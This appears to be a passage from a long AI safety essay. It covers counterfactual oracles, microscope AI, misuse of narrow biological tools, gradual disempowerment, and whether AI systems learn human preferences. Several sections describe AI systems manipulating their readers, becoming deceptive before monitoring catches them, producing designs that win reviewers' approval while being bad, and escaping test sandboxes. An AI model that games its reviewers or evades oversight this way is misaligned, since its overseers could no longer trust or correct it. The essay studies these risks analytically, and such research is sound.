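The expected squared error is smallest when o is E[F | erased], the average value of F in the erased cases. Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so changing o cannot change F, and the oracle's best answer is an honest forecast for a world in which nobody saw it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with Everitt and colleagues' diagrams. In the diagram, no path runs from the answer through the actual world to the score, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

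Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If the prediction was public, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from cases where nobody saw its prediction, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its public predictions stayed too low because they described the profit each company would have made if nobody had seen them.

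With the same numbers, an ordinary oracle scored on the accuracy of its public predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for this company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The prediction would be perfectly accurate mainly because the oracle had made it.

Erasing answers has drawbacks. If the users erase one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred, and for a ten-year forecast it has to wait ten years for the result. Someone must also make sure there is a result to score. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer. When an answer is erased, the users must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

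Restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers protects people whatever its goal, but limits how much it can tell them. A counterfactual oracle can write at length, but it is safe only if it really pursues its score and cannot tamper with the automatic scoring. If training gave it some other goal, as can happen with neural networks, it could use a long answer to manipulate its readers. Both designs also assume that a system can affect the world only through its answers, but in 2026 AI agents under test reached real systems from environments meant to be isolated.

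### Studying the model instead of asking it

An alternative is to study what the system has learned without asking it for advice. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes this approach as microscope AI, based on an idea from Chris Olah. People train a model to predict data, then examine its internal workings to find out what it has learned. They use that knowledge to make decisions themselves and never run the model as an agent. For example, biologists might train a model to predict which patients will develop a disease, then discover that it relies on a combination of blood measurements that nobody had thought important. They could then test the discovery in the usual way.

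The model in this example does not compose a message for its readers, so it has much less opportunity to manipulate them than an oracle does. But the biologists need tools that show accurately what the model has learned. The proposal also requires them to check that the model only makes predictions and does not search for actions that would achieve some goal. Hubinger doubts that people can always separate prediction from search. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this person in this situation?" probably has to do some kind of search. The check would come too late if a model could become deceptive before the tools detected the search.

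Microscope AI would also be too slow for many jobs. A person cannot study a model's workings every time a robot moves its hand. Hubinger thinks the proposal would work better where people make a few important decisions, because better understanding might then be nearly as valuable as an AI that decides for them. A central bank, for instance, sets interest rates only a few times a year and could spend weeks studying what a model had learned about inflation.

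### Misuse of systems that work as intended

None of these designs stops people from deliberately using the system to do harm. The system needs no goal of its own for this, because the user supplies one. A criminal could use a low-bandwidth oracle to find out which of eight targets has the weakest security, even if the oracle isn't trying to escape. People could learn dangerous things from microscope AI as easily as useful ones. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in one dangerous field is enough to cause a disaster, and compares such a system to a toddler with a gun.

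The most serious examples are biological design tools, which learn from large biological datasets and help researchers predict or design biological molecules. Like AlphaFold, they are narrow but not strictly confined. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that AI tools of this general type already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy, but could also lower the technical and financial barriers to misuse. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, also warns that people could use the models that advance medicine to cause harm.

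Such tools are numerous and often easy to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The analysts who made the count examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so their developers could not easily withdraw them. That percentage matches eight tools out of thirteen, so it probably describes a very small group.

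These figures show that potentially dangerous tools exist and that many people can get them, but not how much the tools would help someone cause a pandemic. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a report from the US National Academies, found that the tools still had important limits. For example, biological models have limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, according to a 2025 post that reproduces the finding. Progress has continued since then, though Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes it as "steady, incremental" as of spring 2026. Someone also has to turn a computer design into a physical thing before it can hurt anyone, which gives laboratories, suppliers and governments a chance to intervene. But the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA do not yet bind the whole private market.

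The limits of each tool may matter less if people combine tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a general AI agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that neither shows when evaluators test it alone. For example, an agent might let someone without training operate a tool that previously required an expert. A developer who had tested a narrow tool carefully, but only on its own, would then have missed part of the danger.

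This evidence supports concern about catastrophe much better than concern about extinction. A pandemic could kill millions without coming close to killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people imagine. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises his findings: AI-caused extinction is possible but extremely difficult, and a pandemic is a more plausible route to it than nuclear war or climate change. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes including engineered biology, concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

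People could also use narrow AI to cause an existential catastrophe by establishing a permanent tyranny. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that a ruler needs many people to stay in power, and that AI could reduce the number. Surveillance programs could replace informers and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers. Unlike the people they replace, programs that only recognise faces or aim weapons cannot turn against the ruler. A small group with enough of these systems might hold on to power indefinitely, even if each system could do only its own job. This is only a possibility, but Ngo thought it more likely if AI progress was fast and led to severe inequality.

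### Harm that builds up slowly

The harms considered so far involve a manipulative system or a malicious user, but Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, described a catastrophe that might need neither. Human reasoning now largely determines the course of events. As AI improves, more decisions will go to systems that people have selected by trial and error because they score well on something easy to measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than safety, and a company can measure profit more easily than its value to society. Christiano feared that the pursuit of such measures would gradually replace human intentions in determining society's direction.

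Ngo objected that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that people tend to stop seriously harmful uses. Google's search engine is built around easily measured goals, but it has made people much better informed. He also doubted that narrow systems could do what the story required. A police system that kept reported crime low by deceiving the public would have to defeat surveys, journalists and independent researchers, perhaps for years. A system that could plan this would be a general-purpose agent with a bad goal, which is the more familiar danger from AI. It would also be clever enough to follow vague instructions, so its builders would have less need to give it a crude numerical target.

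He thought competition would not force people to hand over this much power either. Large technology companies have plenty of money to spare, governments regulate important industries heavily, and firms often succeed through innovation, which is hard to measure.

Christiano replied that he had not been talking about narrow systems. The AI in his story understood the world well, but people would choose AI systems by trial and error, without understanding how they worked. He agreed that AI could bring enormous benefits, but he worried that humanity's relative influence could shrink even while people grew richer. Ngo answered that a few centuries ago someone could have made the same complaint about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano thought the comparison failed because people can apply physical power to any goal, whereas automated reasoning may work better for some goals, especially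 those people can measure, than for others.

They still disagreed largely about whether better measurements would save people. Ngo distinguished the easily obtained feedback that developers use in training from the laborious checks that people can make on a finished system. Thousands of researchers might spend years studying one important AI, which would have had no practice at fooling them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the feedback and the checks. Developers would look for systems that also passed the laborious checks, and a method that worked on tasks lasting from one second to one month would need to extend only a little further to work on two-year tasks. A system that passed a two-year check might still only be good at looking helpful.

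The exchange mostly supports the confinement claim. Christiano informally agreed that reasoning which does not steer events towards goals is not a concern. Ngo found Christiano's argument more convincing once he understood that it was about more capable systems. Neither argued that a theorem prover or a protein model could cause such a catastrophe by itself. They left open what would happen if narrow systems took over a large part of the economy.

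*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI takes over most of the work throughout society, these institutions can prosper without most people and will be under less pressure to serve them.

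Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue. Such a state can neglect its citizens more easily because it does not depend on their taxes. A government that taxed AI companies and sent everyone a monthly payment might make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so trouble in one part of society would spread to the others. People might be comfortable and still have little say. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

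The argument applies poorly to a few narrow systems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and left people free to do other work. The danger they describe comes from AI that can replace people across almost all mental work. A thousand narrow systems could have much the same effect if together they covered most jobs. The danger depends on how much human work remains necessary, and limiting each system to one domain does not control that total.

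Early warning signs might be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, the share of tasks that only people can do steadily falls to zero. Wages rise for a while, then collapse before machines take over the last tasks. Workers could be doing better than ever a few years before losing most of their bargaining power.

Jedlička criticises this kind of scenario for leaving out resistance. Its feedback loops only make things worse, and it assumes people would lose control without strikes, new political movements or serious conflict. The history of technology gives him good reason to expect opposition. Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that companies and countries that refused to use AI would fall behind those that used it. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power without a struggle, but it doesn't show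 that resistance would succeed, and a violent conflict over AI could bring dangers of its own.

If a gradual loss of control did happen, testing systems one at a time would not reveal it, because every system could do exactly what its owner asked and pass every safety test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this loss as a risk with many contributors and no single defining event.

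### Narrow systems that speed up general AI

A narrow system can also add to existential risk by helping people build a more dangerous one. For example, suppose a program that designs computer chips has information only about circuits, and none about AI or people. If its designs reduce the cost of computing by 20%, a company can buy 25% more computing for the same money and train a larger general-purpose model. The program has then brought forward whatever dangers the larger model poses.

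Hubinger raises this problem for STEM AI, his term for a system that works only on science, engineering and mathematics. Such a system could advance technology greatly without helping anyone understand how to make AI share human goals, because its safety depends on it not thinking about people. The new technology might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggests choosing projects that could help with safety, such as simulating a human brain on a computer, but he is unsure whether this would work.

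A single chip-design program would probably make general AI arrive only slightly sooner, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how AI progresses. They point out that programmers have used software to build better software for decades. Compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, saved enormous amounts of labour, and more recently Meta used older versions of its Llama language models to generate training data for a newer one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep speeding up AI development smoothly, without a sudden jump. But even a smooth acceleration leaves less time for safety research, unless that research speeds up as well.

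Even the most strictly confined system can cause this kind of harm. Suppose a theorem prover, trained only on machine-generated mathematics, finds a much faster way to multiply large tables of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on such multiplications, so every company that trains large models could soon train bigger ones on the machines it already owns. Checking the proof more carefully would not prevent this, because the proof is correct.

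## Whether a system in use must learn about human preferences

The preferences claim is that AI systems that operate in the real world will probably learn about people and their preferences. This could mean being able to predict what people will do, represent what they prefer, or act on those preferences, and a system can have any of these abilities without the others.

The program that controls the lifts in an office building may learn from past records that crowds arrive at nine in the morning, and send empty lifts to the ground floor just before then. The program is making a prediction about people, but it can serve their preference for short waits without representing that preference, because its engineers already knew that people dislike waiting and scored the program on waiting times.

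A system that learns what people want will not necessarily try to give it to them. A fraudster's chatbot could work out that a lonely man wants company, predict which messages he will answer, and use this knowledge to empty his bank account. Whether a system in use must learn about human preferences therefore depends on what it must predict and represent.

### How information about people gets in

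Most systems that hold a lot of information about people got it mainly from their training data. Human writing contains a lot of this information because it records what people believe, want, fear and regret. Laboratory measurements usually contain some, but much less. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures worked out by biologists, who tend to study proteins that matter for medicine. In principle, a reader who knew nothing about humans could infer from these structures which diseases worry them. That inference would be of little use for AlphaFold's task, which is only to predict the shapes of proteins.

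People also reveal something about themselves when they choose and word a task. This is hard to avoid in Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a city's transit system, because a request for buses and trains implies passengers who have to get to work and home again. One reader of their post argued that practically any useful description of the world implicitly reflects a human point of view. For instance, to measure how much an AI has changed its surroundings, a designer has to decide which changes count, and counting a broken cup but not rearranged dust already relies on human values. The reader thought only fundamental physics might be free of this influence, and was unsure even of that.

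Another reader replied that designers should ask whether a piece of information creates a particular danger, rather than apply a standard that only fundamental physics can meet. Asking about particular dangers seems the better test, because a system could learn from a rule about broken cups that somebody cares about cups, but this would hardly help it deceive its owner.

Feedback can contain very little information about people or a lot. Results feedback is based only on the answer, as when a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Process feedback is also based on how the system reached the answer. A teacher who marks a pupil's working gives process feedback, and the marks depend on the teacher's own ideas about good reasoning.

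Even without human writing or ratings, a system may find evidence of human choices in its surroundings. A robot alone in a kitchen could observe that the knives are in a drawer and the glasses are upright. The people who live there arranged them that way, which indicates what they want.

Finally, a system can learn about its users while they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot about school places and mortgage rates probably reveals their rough age and family situation, and their spelling may reveal their country. A language model can use such clues because it learned to predict text, and what people write next depends on who they are. If the model can also read their email or earlier conversations, it can learn their tastes, habits and worries. A weather model gets no such information, because its users' reactions to the forecast never reach it.

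### Shah's argument in bits

Rohin Shah argued, in a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant's post, that the most useful systems will have to learn about people. His argument treats instructions as information. Suppose a system could behave in a million different ways, and its owner wants only one of them. Picking out that one takes about 20 bits of information, because 2^20 is about a million. A rule that excludes half of the behaviours supplies one bit. A rule that excludes 999 out of every 1,000 supplies about ten bits, but still leaves a thousand behaviours to choose from.

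Shah thought that impact measures, which penalise an AI for changing its surroundings too much, provide relatively little information about how it should behave. They rule out some harmful behaviour but do little to show which of the remaining behaviours would be useful. He also worried that a measure strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would stop the AI from doing anything.

Shah concluded that the most useful systems will be the ones that receive the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. Such a system must understand people very well, so it will have a model of humans even if nobody built one deliberately. Designers who keep these models out will have to accept less useful systems. Shah allowed a possible exception for tools that work from a formal specification, but he expected their usefulness to be limited too.

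This argument is weakest where it moves from information about the desired behaviour to knowledge of people. The bits measure how much somebody has narrowed the choice of behaviours, which can be a great deal even if the system knows nothing about that person. The rules of Go fit on a page, but almost every possible way of playing would lose to a champion, so an instruction to win excludes nearly all of them. AlphaGo Zero found a way to win through practice. A chemist who asks for a molecule that binds to a certain protein also excludes nearly every molecule without telling the system much about chemists.

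Nobody could write such a specification for a birthday party. A good plan depends on whether the guest of honour likes surprises, which relatives don't get along and how much the host is willing to spend. To plan parties well, an assistant would have to learn these things or make good guesses based on what people are usually like. Shah's argument is strong for tasks whose success depends on what particular people want, but weak for tasks where a short test that does not mention people can define success.

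In his conversation with Garrabrant two years later, Shah drew a similar distinction. He suggested rating how much a system models humans from 0 to 10, and said the rating depends mainly on the system's task and much less on the source of its feedback. A physics system trained on human judgements could be very capable and still know little about people, while a sales and marketing system would have to know a lot about them however it was trained.

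Garrabrant objected that some training methods require people to oversee how a system reasons, which brings in information about people even when the task does not. Shah agreed that such process feedback would do this, since nobody seems to have a standard for good reasoning that is independent of humans. He guessed that it might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted making up, but add only 1% to that in a sales system. The same amount of added information could produce both figures, because selling requires far more information about people than physics does.

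### Reading preferences from a room

The traces that people leave in their surroundings are harder to keep from a system than ratings or text, because a system that works among people will come across them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes how a system could use these traces to infer what people want. In the main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been moving around the room. If she did not care about it, she might well have broken it by now, so its condition is evidence that she does care.

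A simplified version shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that Alice cares about the vase. She never breaks it if she cares, but otherwise she has a 25% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room. If the vase survives one crossing, the probability that she cares rises to 57%. An indifferent Alice would leave it intact through ten crossings only about 6% of the time (0.75^10), so if it survives all ten, the probability that she cares rises to about 95%.

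The full method compares many possible preferences at once. It describes the room by features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and gives each feature a weight in Alice's reward. For any set of weights θ, the probability of the state s that the robot observes is a sum over everything that might have happened earlier:

p(s | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s

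These probabilities are based on the assumption that Alice usually chooses actions that bring her more reward but sometimes makes mistakes. The method searches for the weights that best explain the observed state, while accounting for how plausible they were beforehand. The robot then combines these weights with the reward for its assigned task, so it goes to the purple door but walks around the vase.

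Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot had no task but found two apples in a basket near some trees, and started to harvest apples. In another, a toy train was running round a track. A simpler robot, which lost reward for any change to its surroundings, immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences left the train alone. Alice could have broken the train but had not, which was evidence that she wanted it intact.

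The method failed when the robot knew that Alice's route did not pass near the vase. Alice would have left that vase intact even if she were indifferent to it, so the robot learned nothing from its condition and broke it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it avoided the same vase, because it considered routes on which she could have broken it. The result also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been there. Two apples in a basket are good evidence that she is interested in apples if she has been in the garden for a few minutes, but not if she has been there all day. Shah and colleagues also mention that the method would miss people's preference for air that contains oxygen, because people did not put the oxygen there and its presence is no evidence of what they were trying to do.

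These experiments show that a room can contain information about preferences even if nobody in it says or rates anything, but not that every system in the room will learn it. The researchers gave their robot the rules of its world, a list of features that included broken vases, and the assumption that somebody with aims had been there. Working out why the vase was still in one piece would do little to improve the score of a robot vacuum cleaner scored only on dust.

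Later work removed some of this help. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) described a system that learned its own features and learned to infer from a state the actions that had probably produced it. It could reproduce a particular skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, after seeing a single state. But that state came from a simulated expert that performed the skill as well as possible, while real rooms contain the results of many people's half-finished projects, accidents and changes of mind.

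### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The inference about the vase depends on assuming that Alice is fairly good at getting what she wants. Otherwise, the intact vase could mean that she wants to smash it and has failed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem arises with any behaviour.

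They divide a person into a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If the person's behaviour in every situation is π, then p(R) = π. Now define a reversed planner, −p, which responds to any reward as the original planner would respond to its opposite. Combining the reversed planner with the reversed reward gives:

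(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A woman who takes an umbrella whenever it rains may want to stay dry and know how to do it. Or she may want to get wet and be so bad at it that she always does the reverse. The second explanation reverses both what she wants and how she acts on it, and the two reversals cancel out. Both explanations therefore predict the same behaviour in all weathers, so watching her for longer cannot show which is right.

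Armstrong and Mindermann found that favoring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By this measure, the second explanation is only slightly more complex than the first, because adding the two reversals makes the program only slightly longer. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. One is that the woman wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that at every moment she wants exactly what she is doing and never makes a mistake.

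A sensible explanation has to be more complicated because it must also specify which of her actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Psychologists have found, for example, that seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument here is informal because nobody has precisely defined a sensible explanation. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a strange enough language could make any explanation short.

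A system that guessed a person's preferences wrongly could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if nothing is known about how rational a person is, no policy is safe for every reward the person might have. Whatever the system does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

People nevertheless interpret each other's behaviour all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these beliefs do not come from observation alone. For example, people might assume that someone who gasps as a vase falls did not want it to break.

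A language model may pick up many of these assumptions from human writing, in which people often explain, excuse and regret what they did. It could then predict quite accurately which of a stranger's actions other people would call mistakes. But these judgements are themselves human behaviour, and the system's builders would still have to decide whether to treat them as a guide to preferences. The judgements are also not very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently if an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

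This result weakens the part of the claim about preferences, but not the part about prediction. With enough data, a system could predict everything people do and still be unable to tell, from their behaviour alone, which actions gave them what they wanted. Being able to predict people may be all that a system needs to deceive them.

### When systems learn about people in practice

In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) tested a version of the preferences claim directly, though on a very small scale. A reinforcement learning agent in a grid world could press a button to collect apples. If it took too many, a simulated person became angry and started to take them away, which reduced the agent's reward. The agent could prevent this by switching on an electric fence, but the fence also reduced its reward for as long as it was on. The agent therefore did best by switching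 the fence on just before the person became angry.

Nobody told the agent about anger. To check whether its neural network had learned about it anyway, Wichers trained a separate program to judge from the network's internal activity whether the person was satisfied. The program's score was the probability that it would rank a random case of satisfaction above a random case of dissatisfaction, so guessing would score 0.5. With only 50 labelled examples, the program scored 0.93. A program that judged from the picture of the grid scored 0.80.

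In another version, the person still took apples but the agent lost no reward. A program that used this agent's internal activity scored 0.79, almost the same as the 0.78 Wichers got from the picture alone. So the agent seems to have learned about the person's mood only when the mood affected its reward.

That pattern is more informative than the high score, since Wichers designed the main task so that an agent could do well only by anticipating the anger. It is less clear that the agent represented a preference. The simulated person followed one simple rule about apples, and an agent that had learned only to predict when it would lose apples would have produced much the same internal activity. The difference between predicting a loss and representing a preference would matter more with a real person, who might be angry for many reasons and show it in many ways.

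Wichers expected agents in the real world to learn much more about people, because even an agent with bad aims would have to understand what people value to predict when they would shut it down. This is plausible for an agent that makes long-term plans and loses something if people stop it, but it does not apply to a program whose score would be the same whether or not anyone switched it off afterwards.

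Chatbots fit the preferences claim very well. They learn from human writing and people's ratings, and during use they also have to work out what a user means, which often depends on the user's goal. A coding agent built on the same kind of model keeps the model's knowledge of people even when its task has nothing to do with them.

Many other systems operate in the real world without needing to learn about human preferences. A weather model can learn that a city is warmer than the countryside around it without representing the people who live there, even though they affect the temperatures it takes in. AlphaFold has even less to do with human behaviour, because people's interest in a protein doesn't affect how it folds.

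Weather models and AlphaFold only make predictions, so they arguably do not operate in the world, but a controller for a fusion experiment does. DeepMind and physicists in Lausanne trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. The network reads magnetic sensors and adjusts the coils' voltages many times a second. In training, its score depended on how closely a simulated plasma matched the shape the physicists requested. Their request shows something about what they wanted, but the network can produce the shape without representing the physicists or their reasons for wanting it.

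A defender of the claim could exclude all these systems by saying that only systems that deal with people operate in the real world. That would make it almost true by definition that such systems learn about people, and designers of systems that work on weather, proteins or plasma could no longer learn anything from the claim.

### Human concepts in a system that never saw human games

More generally, some readers of Kumar and Garrabrant's post worried that human patterns might get into a system even when its builders believe it has none. People choose the hardware, training methods and data for every AI system, and they are bad at noticing their own assumptions. AlphaZero is a good place to look for such patterns, because it learned chess only by playing against itself.

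In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that human players use. They gave the network positions from human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of its main layers produced. They then tested whether a weighted sum of these numbers could predict the value of a concept, such as king safety. For comparison, they also tried to predict the concept from the raw description of the board, and to predict random values from the network's numbers.

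One of the most complex concepts was the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position. After AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, McGrath and colleagues could predict this score from the numbers in its tenth layer with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Early in training, the predictions were very poor. The researchers could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. They could hardly predict a few concepts, disproportionately those about pawns.

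The method finds correlations, so it cannot prove that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves. The network might contain something that usually correlates with king safety but is not quite the same. Still, the results make it likely that a system can arrive at many human ideas about a subject without human examples.

People use the concept of king safety, but it describes chess positions and helps any player win, so finding it in AlphaZero does not mean that AlphaZero has learned about humans. A weather model that learned to recognise storms would also share a concept with people, because storms exist. Finding a human concept inside a system is therefore weak evidence that the system has a model of humans, unless the concept is about people.

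AlphaZero also seems to have learned things about chess that people have not. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) compared the network's internal activity on 17,184 positions from its own games with that on the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for its own games and 7,857 for the human ones. They took the extra 5% as a hint that AlphaZero's games contained concepts missing from human play.

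The researchers then searched for these concepts and kept those that another AI could learn and that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did. They used the remaining concepts to make puzzles for four leading grandmasters. Each player tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. One player's score rose from 0% to 42%, and the others gained 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

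The numbers are small. The player who gained six points saw 48 puzzles over the whole experiment, so the improvement probably amounts to one more correct answer. All four players studied the solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and a "correct" answer only meant the move that AlphaZero preferred. But the players' comments support the idea that they had learned something. They described some moves as new or unnatural, and one grandmaster came to appreciate a bishop move meant to provoke a weakness in Black's pawns.

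If this finding holds up, experts can learn from a system that has no information about them and did not learn from them. That is evidence against a strong reading of Shah's argument, which says that a system needs a lot of information about people to be very useful to them. Chess is a favourable case, though, because its rules define winning exactly.

### A narrower version of the claim

The commenter's claim about preferences is too broad, but a narrower version fits the evidence. A system will probably learn to predict people if it learns mainly from what they write or do, or if their behaviour affects its score and it can score better by anticipating them. If people's approval is part of its training, it will also learn what they approve of. Its builders need assumptions they cannot get from the data to infer what people would want on reflection.

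On this version, chatbots and coding agents will almost certainly have models of humans, while weather models and plasma controllers need not. A trading program is in between. Prices depend on what other traders hope and fear, but the program may do well by following price patterns without representing any trader.

A system can also move from one group to the other when its owners give it more to do. A program that balances an electricity grid has to forecast demand, which rises when people cook dinner and heat their homes, but it can treat demand as a function of the hour and the temperature. If the grid's owners then let it set prices, and score it on how well it prevents shortages, it would benefit from learning how customers respond to each price, including how much they will pay to keep the heating on during a cold night. The program would then be acquiring information about what people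 prefer, without reading human writing or asking anyone what they want.

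## Whether a system is safer when it knows little about people

Knowledge about people can make a system more useful and, if something goes wrong, more dangerous. A program that sets electricity prices could use what it learns about customers to prevent shortages or to charge them the most on the coldest night. Kumar and Garrabrant gave six reasons for concern. Reviewers may find it harder to judge the work of a system that knows what they like, and bugs may have worse results. The system may be able to manipulate people, and outsiders may be able to threaten it. It might also create simulated minds that suffer, or contain parts with goals of their own. Rohin Shah responded in early 2021 and accepted only the concern about manipulation without reservation.

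### Judging a design that suits its judges

Kumar and Garrabrant use their transit example to show the problem reviewers face. Engineers run an AI in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) on data from an invented city, then test whether it still works on stranger invented cities. The AI produces designs that look sensible, with figures and arguments to support them, and the engineers must decide whether to trust it with the real city.

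If the AI knows about traffic but not about engineers, a design that looks good is probably good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If it also knows what engineers approve of, the design may look good because it matches their preferences rather than because it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a student's mark measures how well they know the subject if they studied it, but increasingly measures how well they take exams if they studied only past papers.

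Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good. Reviewers pass 90% of the good designs and 5% of the 900 bad ones, so 90 good designs and 45 bad ones pass. The probability that a passing design is good is:

90 / (90 + 45) = 0.67

Now suppose the AI has learned what reviewers like, and half of its bad designs pass. The reviewers are just as careful as before, but they now pass 450 bad designs along with the 90 good ones:

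90 / (90 + 450) = 0.17

The reviewers would also see the share of designs that pass rise from 13.5% to 54%, and might well take this as a sign that the AI had improved.

An independent audit of the output, against a standard the AI did not optimise for, would undo much of the damage. If the engineers run the passing designs through a traffic simulation that also passes 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones, a design that passes both checks has a 0.78 probability of being good. This works only if the AI has not learned to exploit the simulation too.

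Shah agreed that weaker audits add some risk, but he thought getting the AI's aims right in the first place mattered far more. With the same numbers, if bad designs passed the audit half the time, the AI's share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to about 53% before a passing design was as trustworthy as it was originally. Knowledge of people could therefore be worth having even though it weakens the audit, but only if it greatly increased the share of good designs.

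He also argued that an AI needs some information about people to pass any reasonable audit, since the audit checks whether the design is what people want. That is true, but it can need very little. An AI could learn that passengers want short, reliable journeys without learning what kind of chart persuades a transport committee.

Even if the AI knows nothing about its reviewers, engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs, adjust the AI and try again may eventually get a design whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying because it happens more slowly. Engineers might reject a dozen versions in a year, while an AI with a good model of the engineers could discard millions of unconvincing designs before showing them anything.

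In an early experiment with optimising for approval, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare pieces of text, built a model of their judgements and used it to train a language model (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). After 60,000 comparisons, the language model had mostly learned to copy when summarising news articles and online posts, according to OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people.

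The paid raters strongly preferred the copied summaries to the human ones. The researchers disagreed, because the human summaries were accurate and gave a better idea of the whole article. They suspected that the raters, who wanted to work quickly, had adopted a rule of choosing whatever was copied. The raters liked the article's first three sentences even better than the model's summaries.

Optimising for approval did make the news summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 accurate after the training, compared with 6 of 30 before it. The raters' approval reflected accuracy well but was a poor guide to whether a summary captured the main point. The researchers discovered this difference because they judged the summaries by their own standard, which the model had not been trained on.

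### A bug that reversed the goal

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming mistakes, such as a reversed sign that makes a program seek what it should avoid. Engineers who try to build one design may accidentally build a similar one, so they should want all similar designs to be safe as well. If a mistake made an AI intended for a limited task pursue some goal without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the goal were abstract, like solving puzzles, than closely connected to what people want.

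OpenAI's researchers made this mistake in the same series of experiments. They were training GPT-2, a language model, to continue passages in a positive tone. The model was rewarded for text that people were predicted to rate highly and penalised for drifting away from natural language. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote fluently but was now optimised for bad ratings.

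The raters' instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only such text. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. OpenAI suggested that a device like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line, could have prevented this by letting any rater halt the training.

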